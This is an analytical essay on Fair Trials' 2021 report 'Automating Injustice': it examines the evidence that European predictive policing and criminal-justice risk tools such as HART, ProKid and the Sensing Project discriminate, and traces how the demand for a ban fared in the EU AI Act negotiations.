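# Fair Trials' 2021 report "Automating Injustice" and the call to ban predictive policing in Europe

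## What is "Automating Injustice", and what did it ask for?

Predictive policing is the use of data analysis to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, so that police can act beforehand. During the 2010s, police forces in several European countries adopted such tools. Some map where burglaries are likely, and others score or list people as likely offenders. Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* (2021) is a 48-page report on these tools and similar ones used in prosecution, sentencing and prisons, and its main recommendation is a legal ban.

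Fair Trials is a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for the right to a fair trial. Stephen Jakobi, a human rights lawyer, founded it in 1992 as Fair Trials Abroad, and it now works mainly on criminal justice in Europe. It released *Automating Injustice* on 9 September 2021, less than a month before the European Parliament was due to debate police and judicial use of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *NGO Fair Trials calls on EU to ban predictive policing systems* (2021). The report is an advocacy document, so its findings, the inferences Fair Trials draws from them and the demands it makes need to be considered separately.

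Fair Trials describes its method in one footnote, which lists open-source research, freedom of information requests, reviews of published literature, and interviews with affected people, lawyers, practitioners and experts. The footnote does not mention testing the systems, and the report's figures on accuracy and error come from police forces, government evaluations and academics. Fair Trials looked for common types of system and for those with the "most harmful impact". Because it chose cases partly for their harm, they can show that the harm occurs but not how common it is among European police tools.

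Fair Trials produced the report itself, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, helped publicise it. EDRi's *Automating Injustice* (2021), a notice for the online launch, invited people to discuss Fair Trials' "new report". EDRi's senior policy adviser, Sarah Chander, spoke at the event. The panel also included Diana Sardjoe, whose children had been subjected to such profiling, and Petar Vitanov, the member of the European Parliament responsible for its report on AI in criminal matters. In March 2022, the two organisations went on to lead more than 40 groups in calling for a ban, which they announced in EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to ban predictive AI systems* (2022).

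### Terms and scope

There is no agreed definition of artificial intelligence, and Fair Trials quotes several without choosing one. The Council of Europe's, for example, covers any machine-based system that recommends, predicts or decides something in pursuit of set objectives. The report also covers automated decision-making (ADM) systems, meaning any system that processes data to produce outputs that influence human decisions, whether or not it counts as AI. Fair Trials included ADM because many criminal justice tools are closer to a scoring sheet than to machine learning. An official enters facts about a person, each fact carries a weight, and the result is a score. Catalonia's prison authorities, for instance, considered machine learning for their RisCanvi tool but decided it would add too little. The consequences for the person scored can be the same with either technique.

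The choice matters for lawmaking, since a statute on AI covers only what it defines as AI. In 2021 this limit looked minor, because the EU's draft law counted ordinary statistical approaches as AI techniques.

A risk assessment is an estimate, often a score or category, of how likely a person is to offend or reoffend. Profiling, in EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Person-based systems score or list individuals by their supposed risk of offending, while place-based systems forecast where and when crime will happen. A proxy is a variable, such as a postcode, that carries information about another, such as ethnicity. A feedback loop arises when predictions direct police attention, which produces new records that then confirm the predictions.

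The draft law was the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) prohibits some uses of AI and allows others, classed as high-risk, if they meet requirements such as testing, documentation and human oversight. The Commission had classed predictive policing as high-risk, Computer Weekly reported, but Fair Trials wanted it banned.

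The report contains 13 case studies, in four groups.

| Use | Systems |
|---|---|
| Policing aimed at individuals | ProKid, Top600, Top400 and the Sensing Project (Netherlands); RADAR-iTE (Germany); National Data Analytics Solution (England) |
| Policing aimed at places | Crime Anticipation System (Netherlands); Delia (Italy); SKALA (Germany) |
| Prosecution | HART (England) |
| Sentencing, probation and prison | OASys with its companion scale OGRS (England and Wales); Cassandra (Ukraine); RisCanvi (Catalonia, Spain) |

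Some of the 13 do not fit the grouping neatly. Fair Trials lists the Sensing Project under individuals, although it scores cars on their way to a shopping centre and is therefore tied to a place. Delia combines forecasts of places with profiles of offenders. Two of the 13, the National Data Analytics Solution and Cassandra, were still at an early stage or in development.

Nine of the systems were from EU countries. The other four were from England and Wales or Ukraine, where an EU ban could not apply. They are still evidence about a type of tool, and the case for European legislation relies on them more than their number suggests, because English police forces and the developers of HART had published a lot about how their systems worked.

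### The two demands

Fair Trials first calls for a ban on police, courts and other criminal justice authorities using AI or ADM to "predict, profile or assess people's risk or likelihood of 'criminal' behaviour". The ban would cover much more than predictive policing. For example, a prison service could no longer score inmates to help decide on day release, even if staff made the final decision.

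The second demand is for strict safeguards on every other use of AI and ADM in criminal justice. Independent testers would have to check each system for bias before deployment and continuously afterwards. To make these tests possible, states would collect criminal justice data broken down by race, ethnicity and nationality. Systems would be open-source, with no trade secret protection, and their outputs would have to be understandable to the people affected and the general public. Authorities would notify people whenever a system contributed to a decision about them. Officials would give written reasons specific to the case, stating what influence the system had, and people would have clear ways to challenge both the decision and the system.

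These conditions would be hard to meet. Fair Trials would keep any system out of use until testing had shown that it did not discriminate, but it notes that most EU states either forbid collecting the ethnic data the tests need or do not routinely collect it. In those countries, the second demand would amount to a moratorium for some time. It is also unclear which systems the demand would cover, since all 13 case studies involve prediction, profiling or risk assessment and so fall under the ban. The closest the report comes to an example is a Ukrainian pilot project for analysing the text of court decisions.

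It is unclear whether the proposed ban covers place-based systems. In the executive summary, Fair Trials lists forecasts for "certain areas or geographic locations" among the systems that reproduce discrimination, and then says that predictive systems in law enforcement "must be banned". But the formal recommendation refers to "people's risk", and the introduction refers more narrowly to risk assessments "against individuals". This wording may not cover a map of likely burglaries, which does not assess any person's risk.

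Read narrowly, the recommendation would leave burglary maps outside both the ban and the safeguards, because the safeguards cover only systems without predictive functions and a burglary map is plainly predictive. Fair Trials is very unlikely to have intended this, since it devoted three case studies to this kind of tool. In March 2022, Fair Trials and its allies also asked for a "full prohibition" on the use of predictive and profiling AI by police and criminal justice authorities. The organisation most likely wanted both kinds of system banned but drafted its key sentence with only one in mind. A legislator who adopted that sentence without the surrounding argument could therefore leave the other kind out.

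### Why a ban and not safeguards

"Putting safeguards or oversight in place is not sufficient", Griff Ferris, Fair Trials' legal and policy officer, said in the organisation's launch statement. One reason is that police records show whom the police stopped, arrested and wrote about, rather than who committed crimes. Fair Trials thinks the bias in these records is so deep-seated that it is "questionable" whether any system could avoid reproducing it. Chander made a related point to Computer Weekly about the Commission's proposal, which required high-quality datasets. She argued that a police force will regard its own operational data as high quality because it trusts the institution that produced them.

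Another reason is opacity. Fair Trials says this arises because companies protect their software as a trade secret and because some machine-learning models are too complex even for experts to interpret. A defendant cannot contest a score without knowing how it was produced. This complaint applies to some of the 13 systems more than others. Amsterdam publishes its criteria for the Top600 and Top400 lists on its website, and a points-based tool is fully transparent once its owner discloses the weights. Disclosure, which Fair Trials asks for in its second demand, would solve much of this problem.

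Fair Trials argues that human review may not correct a bad score because of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on automated output, which can lead reviewers to approve a score without scrutiny. The report supports this with general research on how people use automated systems, but has no measurements from the criminal justice tools themselves. Its most telling evidence comes from lawyers in England and Wales, who told Fair Trials that probation staff let a high OASys score stand without comment but often argue against a low one. This pattern is worrying, but it is an odd example of automation bias, since staff who challenge low scores and not high ones are using their own judgement.

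Fair Trials would want to ban a predictive policing tool even if it had clean data, published weights and diligent reviewers. None of the objections so far would apply to such a tool, but Fair Trials would still oppose it because it thinks it is wrong to act against people before they have done anything.

### The presumption of innocence

The presumption of innocence requires the state to treat an accused person as innocent until it has proved their guilt according to law. It appears in Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and a 2016 EU directive.

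Fair Trials starts with what happens to people after a tool flags them. Those on the Top600 list can expect close police attention, home visits, swift prosecution for minor offences and requests for heavier sentences. The Dutch prosecution service itself calls some of these measures "punishments". A family whose child has a risk profile may have to deal with child protection services. No court could find that these people did what the tool forecasts, because it has not happened. Much of the information behind the forecasts would not prove guilt of any offence. It includes the crimes of relatives and friends, a child's own history as a victim or witness, a past stop and search, and unconfirmed police intelligence. According to Fair Trials, authorities act on correlations in this information as if they were verdicts.

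A high score means that a person shares traits with a group whose members offended at a certain rate. Fair Trials concludes that the score provides no individualised information. That is too strong, since a group's rate does bear on each member's chances, but the rate is a poor ground for imposing a sanction on one of them. In 2017 a group at the Alan Turing Institute and an independent panel on digital policing raised a similar concern in their ethics review of the National Data Analytics Solution, warning of "the reversal of the presumption of innocence on the basis of statistical prediction".

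This has force as a moral argument, at least for lists that carry sanctions. Fair Trials overstates it in the executive summary by calling the undermining of the presumption of innocence the "very purpose" of the systems. Later in the report, it accepts that their aim of preventing crime is legitimate.

The legal argument is much weaker, and Fair Trials concedes that "it is unclear whether these systems also violate the legal presumption of innocence". The presumption generally takes effect when the state charges someone. Fair Trials cites two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that go against its argument. It cites *Gogitidze and Others v. Georgia* (2015) for the general rule that measures before a charge fall outside the presumption, and *Raimondo v. Italy* (1994) for the holding that preventive measures such as surveillance are not criminal sanctions under Article 6. Article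 6(2) still does not normally apply to measures that precede any charge, according to *Article 6 (criminal limb) Presumption of innocence* (2025), a summary by the Court's registry. The Court made an exception in *Batiashvili v. Georgia* (2019), but that case was very different from a risk score, because the authorities had manipulated evidence to insinuate a crime and the insinuation led to a charge.

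The presumption of innocence also stops applying at sentencing, once the prosecution has proved guilt, according to the European Court of Human Rights summary. It therefore doesn't cover OASys where the tool informs a sentence, and it gives little support to the argument against scoring convicted prisoners. HART falls in between, because Durham police used it on suspects when deciding whether to charge them or offer a rehabilitation programme. But a suspect whom the police charge still gets a trial with the presumption intact. Under current law, the presumption would cover few, if any, of the 13 systems.

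Fair Trials tries to get around this using the Court's definitions. A "charge" can exist without formal proceedings if the authorities have substantially affected the person's situation, and putting someone on the Top600 surely does that. But the same definition also refers to an allegation that the person "has committed" an offence, and a forecast contains no such allegation.

Kelly Blount makes a more careful argument in *Applying the Presumption of Innocence to Policing with AI*. She accepts that policing formally lies outside the fair-trial guarantees, but argues that risk assessments serve the same function as a criminal investigation and that police are public authorities whose conduct can mark someone as guilty. Her main point is that arrest records often do not show whether a case ended in acquittal or dismissal, so police who rely on them may be holding failed accusations against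 people. She cites *Asan Rushiti v. Austria* (2000), in which the Court held that officials may not even voice suspicion after a final acquittal, and *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), in which it used the right to private life to protect people without convictions from the stigma of suspicion.

This claim is narrower than Fair Trials' and better founded, since it concerns past accusations rather than future acts, but it has become harder to sustain. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of *Nealon and Hallam v. the United Kingdom* (2024), the Court asked whether the authorities had imputed criminal liability to the person, meaning an opinion that he or she was guilty of the offence to the criminal standard. A score that counts an old arrest as one factor among many does not obviously impute liability in that sense.

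A simpler defence of the tools is that criminal justice has always involved prediction. Judges deciding on bail consider whether the accused will flee or offend again, and parole boards consider much the same about prisoners. The Convention even lets police detain a person when this is reasonably necessary to prevent an offence. According to *Right to liberty and security (Article 5)*, a summary of the case law, the Court's Grand Chamber has accepted this as a ground for detention separate from any suspicion about a past offence. Blount reports that the Court has not imposed a general ban on detention before trial and treats the presumption of innocence as a guide to limiting it.

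The answer rebuts the claim that prediction in itself violates the presumption of innocence, since anyone who holds that view would also have to condemn ordinary bail hearings. It works less well for a system like the Top600. A defendant at a bail hearing is already under reasonable suspicion of a particular act, has a lawyer, and can hear the judge's reasons and appeal. A young man on the Top600 has had no hearing about being listed. He must go a year without an arrest for certain violent crimes to get off the list, but a lawyer quoted by Fair Trials says that police arrest people because they are on it.

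He lacks procedural safeguards that a legislature can supply, such as notice, reasons and a right of challenge, which Fair Trials demands for other kinds of AI. For his case to support a ban, Fair Trials has to show that these safeguards would fail. Its evidence that officials defer to scores is thin, so its argument depends mostly on its claim that the data are discriminatory in a way no procedure could repair.

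## Does the evidence show that these systems discriminate?

A few of the systems in *Automating Injustice* openly used nationality or ethnicity, and the charge that they discriminate is well supported. For most of the others, Fair Trials explains convincingly how discrimination could arise but does not measure it. Its explanation starts with how police get data about people.

### The feedback loop

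Police records reflect police activity as well as crime, so a model trained on them predicts whom the police will record next, and those may not be the people who will offend. If officers act on the prediction, they watch the people it identifies more closely and find more offences among them. Those offences then go into the records used to train the next version of the model.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 offenders. Police patrol the second group more, so they detect and record 40 offenders there and 10 in the first group. A model trained on these records will estimate the risk at 1% in the first group and 4% in the second, although the true rate is 10% in both.

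Testing the model against later police records would not reveal the mistake. If the police work the same way next year, they will again record 10 and 40 offenders, and the forecast will look accurate.

Whether the gap then grows depends on how the police respond. Suppose detection rises in proportion to police attention, and the second group starts with 80% of that attention. If the police then allocate it in proportion to recorded offenders, both attention and recorded offenders stay split 20 to 80, so the loop preserves the original bias without enlarging it. If they instead concentrate on the higher-scoring second group and give it 90% of their attention, they will detect 5% of offenders in the first group and 45% in the second. The apparent difference in risk is now ninefold, although neither group's behaviour has changed.

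The loop also requires records that depend on police attention. Officers find most drug possession by searching people, so more searches mean more recorded offences. Burglaries usually come to light because victims report them, so a burglary map is less vulnerable to the loop. A list of likely burglars is more vulnerable, because victims seldom know who did it and the police choose whom to investigate.

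Fair Trials has good evidence that police attention is unequal. In 2019/20, police in England's West Midlands were four and a half times as likely to stop and search Black people as white people, and only 14% of all searches led to an arrest. The same force led a crime prediction project called the National Data Analytics Solution. An early model in the project used the number of times police had searched a person as a predictor, so a person's score could rise because of searches that had found nothing. In Amsterdam, a 2012 study for the police found that officers treated young Moroccan-Dutch and eastern European men as prime targets. One officer said the decision to stop someone "depends on the district I am in and someone's colour".

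All this makes it hard to treat the records as neutral, though it doesn't prove that the groups offend at equal rates, as they do in the example. There is less evidence for the loop itself. Fair Trials identifies designs that could produce one and quotes people who believe they were caught in one, but it does not measure how much any of the 13 systems increased an existing disparity.

### Nationality and ethnicity as inputs

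The clearest case of discrimination is the Sensing Project in the Dutch city of Roermond, where police wanted to intercept pickpockets and shoplifters on their way to a shopping centre. Cameras tracked passing cars, and an algorithm gave a car points if it was driving from Germany towards the shops, carried several passengers or had a Romanian number plate. A high total produced a "hit", and officers could then stop the car and check the identity of everyone inside.

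According to Fair Trials, which draws on research by Amnesty International, the police's own study had found that about 60% of suspects for these crimes at the shopping centre were Dutch and about 22% were from eastern Europe. The police nevertheless aimed the project at "mobile banditry", which they defined as crime by foreign groups, so it did not target Dutch thieves. The design also created a feedback loop. Even when a stop turned up nothing, police entered the car's details in their system, which raised its score on the next visit.

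A police spokeswoman defended the project in an email that Neslen quoted in *Pushback against AI policing in Europe heats up over racism fears* (2021). She said that an eastern European licence plate alone was "never enough" to attract special attention and that a person always checked the data. But a Romanian plate would still raise a car's score. Fair Trials wrote about the project in the present tense, although it had run only from January 2019 to October 2020. The police told Neslen that they ended it because they lacked the capacity to follow up the data.

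Some other systems also used such information. Until 2017 the Crime Anticipation System, the Dutch police's national crime map, counted the "non-Western" residents of each area, a category that included Turks but not Japanese people. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, takes account of whether a prisoner is Spanish or foreign. Milan's Delia system records the ethnicity of perpetrators, which its developer calls "essential".

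Delia's information can come from a witness describing a particular robber, and any detective would want that description. Counting foreign residents to forecast crime is more troubling because it treats people's origins as a sign of danger when nobody has accused them of anything. How much harm this did depends on the variable's weight, which Fair Trials does not report for either the Dutch map or RisCanvi.

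Ethnicity entered the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) less directly. Police in Durham, in north-east England, used HART to predict whether people under arrest would offend over the next two years. A high-risk rating meant a predicted serious offence, such as robbery or grievous bodily harm, a moderate rating meant a lesser offence, and a low rating meant none. People rated moderate could avoid prosecution by completing a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint.

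Developers from the University of Cambridge and the Durham force built HART using data on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. It was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in this case 509. Each tree used some of 34 variables to assign a person to a category, and the most common category became the forecast. Most of the variables concerned the person's criminal history, but two were based on postcode.

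One of the postcode variables came from Mosaic, a marketing product sold by the data company Experian. Mosaic sorts neighbourhoods into types, partly using names linked to ethnicity, and these types then included "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". Two suspects with identical records could therefore receive different forecasts because of who lived near them. The developers warned that postcodes could create a feedback loop. They thought the variables were unlikely to be a proxy for race in mostly white Durham, but acknowledged that this was untested.

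Durham removed the Mosaic variable after the campaign group Big Brother Watch exposed it in 2018. Fair Trials mentions the removal in its case study, but writes later in the report that HART "uses" such profiles and that it specifically uses ethnicity data. Durham has said race was not a predictor, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. The closest thing to ethnicity data in HART seems to have been whatever Experian built into Mosaic.

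### Differences in error

A more direct test is to compare how often a tool is wrong about different groups. The prison and probation service in England and Wales did this for two predictors in OASys, its system for assessing offenders, one for violent reoffending and one for non-violent reoffending. Fair Trials reports that both predicted reoffending more accurately for white offenders than for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders.

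This is good evidence of unequal performance, since it comes from the service that runs the tool. It shows that courts and probation staff had less reliable information about Black offenders than about white ones. It does not show whether the predictors rated Black offenders too high or too low, and Fair Trials gives no figure for the size of the gap.

A study of young offenders in Catalonia found that machine-learning models predicted reoffending more accurately than SAVRY, a structured assessment in which a professional makes the final judgement. However, among young people who did not reoffend, the models were almost twice as likely to rate a foreigner as high-risk as a Spaniard. The justice system was not using these research models, so the result is a warning about machine learning but does not show that RisCanvi or any of the other 12 systems in *Automating Injustice* made the same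 error.

Such a gap can appear even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in every group 60% of people rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk reoffend.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 25 |
| Rated high-risk who do not reoffend | 20 | 10 |
| All who do not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 33% | 14% |

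Group A's non-reoffenders are more than twice as likely to get a high rating because more of the group is rated high-risk. If foreigners in the Catalan data had a higher rate of recorded reoffending, this could explain some of the gap. The gap would still harm young foreigners who did not reoffend, since they would be wrongly rated high-risk more often, and the higher recorded rate might itself result from closer policing.

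### Who gets onto a list

The Dutch police began using ProKid in 2011 to identify children at risk of becoming offenders. The first version covered children under 12. It drew on police reports about a child, including those in which the child was a victim or witness, and on the records of people living at the same address. It assigned the child one of four colours, from white for no indication of risk to red for the most serious risk. Police could refer children with a worrying rating, and their families, to youth care and child protection services.

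An evaluation for the Dutch justice ministry examined 2,444 children whom an early version of ProKid had rated yellow, orange or red, and judged only 1,542 of the ratings (63%) correct. Fair Trials attributes the problem to system and registration errors and to reports about irrelevant incidents. The evaluation is strong evidence that this version was unreliable, but not that it discriminated by ethnicity, because Fair Trials does not say whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups. The use of victim reports is also objectionable, because a child who has suffered violence at home could receive a worse rating as a result.

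ProKid's ratings later fed into the Top400, Amsterdam's list of children and young people it considers at risk of a criminal career. In July 2016, 125 people were added to the list based on ProKid assessments. One route onto it requires a young person to have been a suspect, including at least once for a serious crime such as robbery or burglary, and to meet several other criteria, such as changing primary school at least three times or being involved in domestic violence, even as a victim. Officials had developed the original criteria by asking local authorities to name their ten most "troublesome" young people and looking for what those young people had in common. If the officials who chose the names were prejudiced, the criteria would have reflected that prejudice.

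The Top600 is for people over 16 whom the city associates with robbery, burglary and serious violence. Its published criteria include arrests as well as sentences. Fair Trials almost certainly mistranslates another criterion as having appeared before a "bankruptcy judge" in the past five years, which would suggest that Amsterdam treats insolvency as a sign of criminality. The Dutch title *rechter-commissaris* covers judges who supervise bankruptcies, but in criminal cases it means an examining magistrate, before whom prosecutors bring suspects they want to keep in custody. That meaning fits a list of criteria about arrests and prosecutions much better.

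The Dutch public broadcaster NPO reported in 2020 that more than a third of the Top600 were of Moroccan descent. Fair Trials calls this a clear example of racial bias, but does not compare the figure with a baseline, such as the share of people of Moroccan descent among those convicted of the relevant crimes in Amsterdam. Without a baseline, the figure cannot show bias. If the share among those convicted were only a tenth, the selection would be adding a large disparity of its own. If it were also a third, the list would match the convictions, but this would not rule out bias because unequal policing also affects who gets convicted.

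People on these lists still describe serious harm. Damien Sardjoe, who was on the Top600 as a teenager after arrests for two street robberies, told Neslen that police raided his home whenever there was a crime in the area. He recalled thinking that since the police already saw him as a criminal, he "might as well do criminal stuff". His account can't show how common this reaction is, but if others share it, a list could increase offending as well as the recording of it.

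### How accurate was HART?

Fair Trials also criticises the systems as inaccurate, and calls HART's overall accuracy of 62% "little better than a guess". The figure is correct, but the description is wrong, because HART chose between three categories and random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The figure comes from a test on nearly 15,000 custody events from 2013. About 48% of the outcomes in that test were moderate, so forecasting "moderate" every time would also have been less accurate than HART.

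Fair Trials also says that HART's high-risk forecasts were 52% accurate. This misreads a figure from *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018) by Oswald, Grace and colleagues, a group that includes two of the tool's developers. They report that HART correctly identified 52.7% of the people who went on to have a high-risk outcome. Only about 34% of its high-risk forecasts proved correct, so Fair Trials overstated their accuracy. Most of the other people rated high-risk went on to commit a less serious offence, but about 12% had no recorded offence in the next two years.

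Some press coverage made the opposite mistake and overstated HART's accuracy. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that HART was 98% accurate for low-risk suspects and 88% accurate for high-risk ones. These figures match the share of forecasts that avoided the most extreme error. About 2% of people rated low-risk went on to commit a serious offence, and 12% of those rated high-risk had no recorded offence.

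HART was probably no longer in use when Fair Trials published its report. Durham stopped using it in September 2020 because of the resources needed to maintain it properly, according to Thompson's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (2022). Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, based on a later freedom of information request, says the force used it until 2021. Either way, the expansion of HART that *Automating Injustice* predicted did not happen.

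The report's information on the National Data Analytics Solution also went out of date quickly. The project had built a model to forecast who, among people already known to the police, would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. Fair Trials cites a precision of 54%, from a briefing note to an ethics committee released by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019). This means that just over half of the people the model flagged in testing committed such an offence. By November 2021, two months after *Automating Injustice* came out, the project had paused the model, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2021).

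### Compared with human judgement

The best objection is that Fair Trials compares these tools with an ideal. Without HART, a custody officer would still have to decide whom to prosecute, and the officer might be just as biased and harder to check. Oswald and colleagues warn against holding algorithms to a standard of accuracy "that does not exist in reality".

Durham tested part of this objection by asking custody officers to make their own forecasts alongside HART's. The study covered people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017 and followed them for two years. In preliminary results that Thompson reports, HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. HART had a clearer advantage when forecasting low risk, at 78.8% to the officers' 66.5%.

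Police can also create a feedback loop without any software. The 2012 Amsterdam study found that officers deliberately stopped people from certain groups because those groups were over-represented in crime statistics. A ban on prediction tools would not stop this. It might also make bias harder to discover, because nobody can inspect the factors behind an officer's hunch, whereas Big Brother Watch could identify the Mosaic variable in HART.

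But the Durham results concern overall accuracy, and an accurate forecaster can still treat groups unequally. In the Catalan study, the machine-learning models were more accurate than the professionals' assessments but less fair to foreigners. A bad variable in HART could also affect everyone it assessed, which Fair Trials puts at 12,200 people, while one prejudiced officer affects only the people that officer meets. Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge researcher who led the Durham study, praised HART for applying the same rules to everyone, but this is only an advantage if the rules are fair. Checking whether they are usually requires data on ethnicity, which most EU countries lack.

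Evidence from the United States suggests that supporters and critics may both exaggerate the effect of advisory tools. A researcher named Stevenson studied pretrial risk assessment in Kentucky by analysing more than a million criminal cases. According to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, she found neither the large efficiency gains that supporters had predicted nor the increase in racial disparities that critics had feared. Judges tended to return to their own methods over time, which may be why the tool changed so little.

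The comparison with human judgement works best for decisions that someone has to make anyway, such as whether to charge a suspect. It is much weaker for the Top600 and the Sensing Project, which created new reasons for police to intervene. Many of the drivers the Sensing Project flagged would otherwise have gone shopping without police intervention.

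## How did the demand for a ban fare in the AI Act negotiations?

The AI Act bans some predictive policing, but the ban is much narrower than the one Fair Trials had asked for. The European Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each settle their own position on the proposal. Their negotiators work out a common text in closed three-way meetings with the Commission, called trilogues.

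### The Commission's proposal

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to prohibit four practices, which Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society* lists as distorting people's behaviour, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring, and identifying people in public by remote, real-time biometrics. The Commission instead put predictive policing in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, under two entries. One covered police assessments of a person's risk of offending or reoffending, and the other covered predictions of crime based on profiling a person, or on someone's personality traits or past criminal behaviour. Both entries concern people, so a burglary map built only from past burglaries would have fallen under neither. Parliament later reused their wording for its ban, which helps explain why it was so hard to extend the ban to place-based systems.

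Campaigners had seen a leaked draft of the Commission's proposal. Shortly before publication, EDRi (2021) and 14 other groups wrote to the Commission's president that the list of prohibitions had "significant gaps", and named predictive policing first among them. Fair Trials did not sign. In its initial response to the published proposal, *EU AI legislation threatens fight against discrimination and injustice*, Fair Trials was hesitant, asking the EU to "restrict" predictive systems but adding that their use "must not be allowed".

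The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the EDPB and EDPS (2021) asked lawmakers to move both Annex III entries into Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. They argued that having a computer classify people by their future behaviour, regardless of their free will, offends human dignity. They also expected police and judges to become dependent on the systems' output.

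Fair Trials asked for the same move in August in its *EU Commission 'AI Act' Consultation* (2021), and wanted the ban to include systems that forecast crime in "geographic or physical locations". *Automating Injustice* came out only a month later, so Fair Trials almost certainly meant the report's ban to cover such systems.

### Parliament's 2021 resolution

Parliament was meanwhile preparing a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law, drafted by the Bulgarian social democrat Petar Vitanov. The resolution was separate from the AI Act. Parliament adopted it in October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions.

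In its 2021 resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, the European Parliament opposed police use of AI to identify likely offenders by making "behavioural predictions on individuals or groups" from past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics. This is weaker than calling for a ban, and the wording was probably deliberate, because Parliament called for bans elsewhere in the resolution, for example on AI that proposes judicial decisions. Fair Trials made the same distinction in the headline of its news item, *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI and calling for ban on judicial AI*.

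Parliament reasoned that predictive policing finds correlations but cannot establish causes or reliably predict what an individual will do. It concluded that a prediction cannot be the "sole basis" for an intervention. This is an odd step in an argument for outright opposition, since it implies that a prediction could be one basis among several. A similar qualification later narrowed the ban in the AI Act.

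Parliament's supporting evidence came from the United States. Police in New York City and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had told visiting members in February 2020 that they had phased out predictive policing because it was ineffective and discriminatory, and had turned to community policing instead. Parliament added that this had led to a fall in crime. It gave no evidence for that causal claim, although it criticised predictive policing in the same paragraph for being unable to answer questions of causality.

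Some members of the European People's Party, the main centre-right group, tried to amend the resolution. Chander and Jakubowska (2021), in *EDRi and 41 human rights organisations call on the European Parliament*, said the amendments would enable "discriminatory predictive policing" and mass biometric surveillance. MEPs rejected them the day before the resolution's official date, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*. The 248 votes against the resolution do not reliably measure support for predictive policing, because MEPs voted on the whole text and much of the dispute was about facial recognition.

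### The coalition and Parliament's ban

On 1 March 2022, Fair Trials and EDRi published a joint statement asking the Council, Parliament and every member state government to add predictive and profiling systems to Article 5. Computer Weekly counted 38 signatories that day. Fair Trials later put the coalition at 51 organisations, including itself and EDRi, although its list has 52 names. The list includes Human Rights Watch and the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe.

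The coalition's full text, in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*, covers predictions about "individuals, groups and areas or locations", which closed a gap in the report's recommendation. The coalition also made a stronger claim about discrimination than *Automating Injustice*, which had called it "questionable" whether any system could avoid reproducing bias. Six months later, the coalition stated that all such systems would reinforce bias, but it gave no new evidence.

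Some signatories may have wanted less than a permanent ban. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, founder of the algorithmic auditing firm Eticas, told Computer Weekly that Eticas signed because of a lack of accountability. She wanted developers to prove they had taken every possible precaution against bias, and feared the expansion of AI into high-risk areas "unless a regulatory ecosystem is in place". These conditions for using the tools are closer to Fair Trials' second demand than to its first.

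In April 2022 the two parliamentary committees in charge of the AI Act produced their draft report, written by Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Fair Trials' *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI* reproduces their amendment, which would prohibit AI "for making individual risk assessments of natural persons". The amendment combined the Commission's two Annex III entries almost word for word, and so would have banned what the Commission had proposed to allow. They justified the ban by saying that predictive policing "violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence" and carries a particular risk of discrimination.

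Griff Ferris of Fair Trials called the draft a "huge step" but said the ban must also cover systems that target places, which the draft did not mention.

The committees voted on a wider version of the ban in May 2023. According to Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on "discriminatory and unjust" predictive policing*, this version covered risk assessments of "natural persons or groups thereof" and barred systems from using a person's location, among other characteristics, to predict crime. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, and its text applied to administrative offences as well as crimes.

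Even this version did not clearly cover place-based systems. A person's location is information about that person, but a map that ranks streets by past burglaries does not assess any individual. A map that also counted residents of foreign origin, as the Dutch Crime Anticipation System did until 2017, would have been harder to classify, because it arguably predicted crime from the characteristics of a group.

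### What the governments wanted

The Council settled its position in December 2022. In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Patricia García Majado traces the history of Article 5 and finds that the Council amended the Commission's proposed prohibitions but added none of its own. García Majado's source for this is a Council draft from November 2021, a year before the final position. The ban on predictive policing entered the trilogues as Parliament's demand.

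Governments took an early interest in the AI Act's prohibitions and high-risk rules. The Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) compiles written comments from 17 member states on the articles containing them. These states include the Netherlands, Italy and Spain, which account for seven of the 13 systems in *Automating Injustice*.

The member states' motives are less well documented than the campaigners'. Fair Trials says that member states "pushed hard to remove or water down" many of the prohibitions, and that an early Council compromise was too vague to have banned any discriminatory system then in use. Fair Trials opposed these efforts, and its account doesn't name any governments or give their reasons. García Majado suggests that one motive was that several states already used predictive tools for security purposes. She finds it unsurprising that the ban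 was relaxed to suit them, but she cites another scholar's forecast, not a statement by any government. She also infers that lawmakers thought a wider ban would interfere with other important EU objectives.

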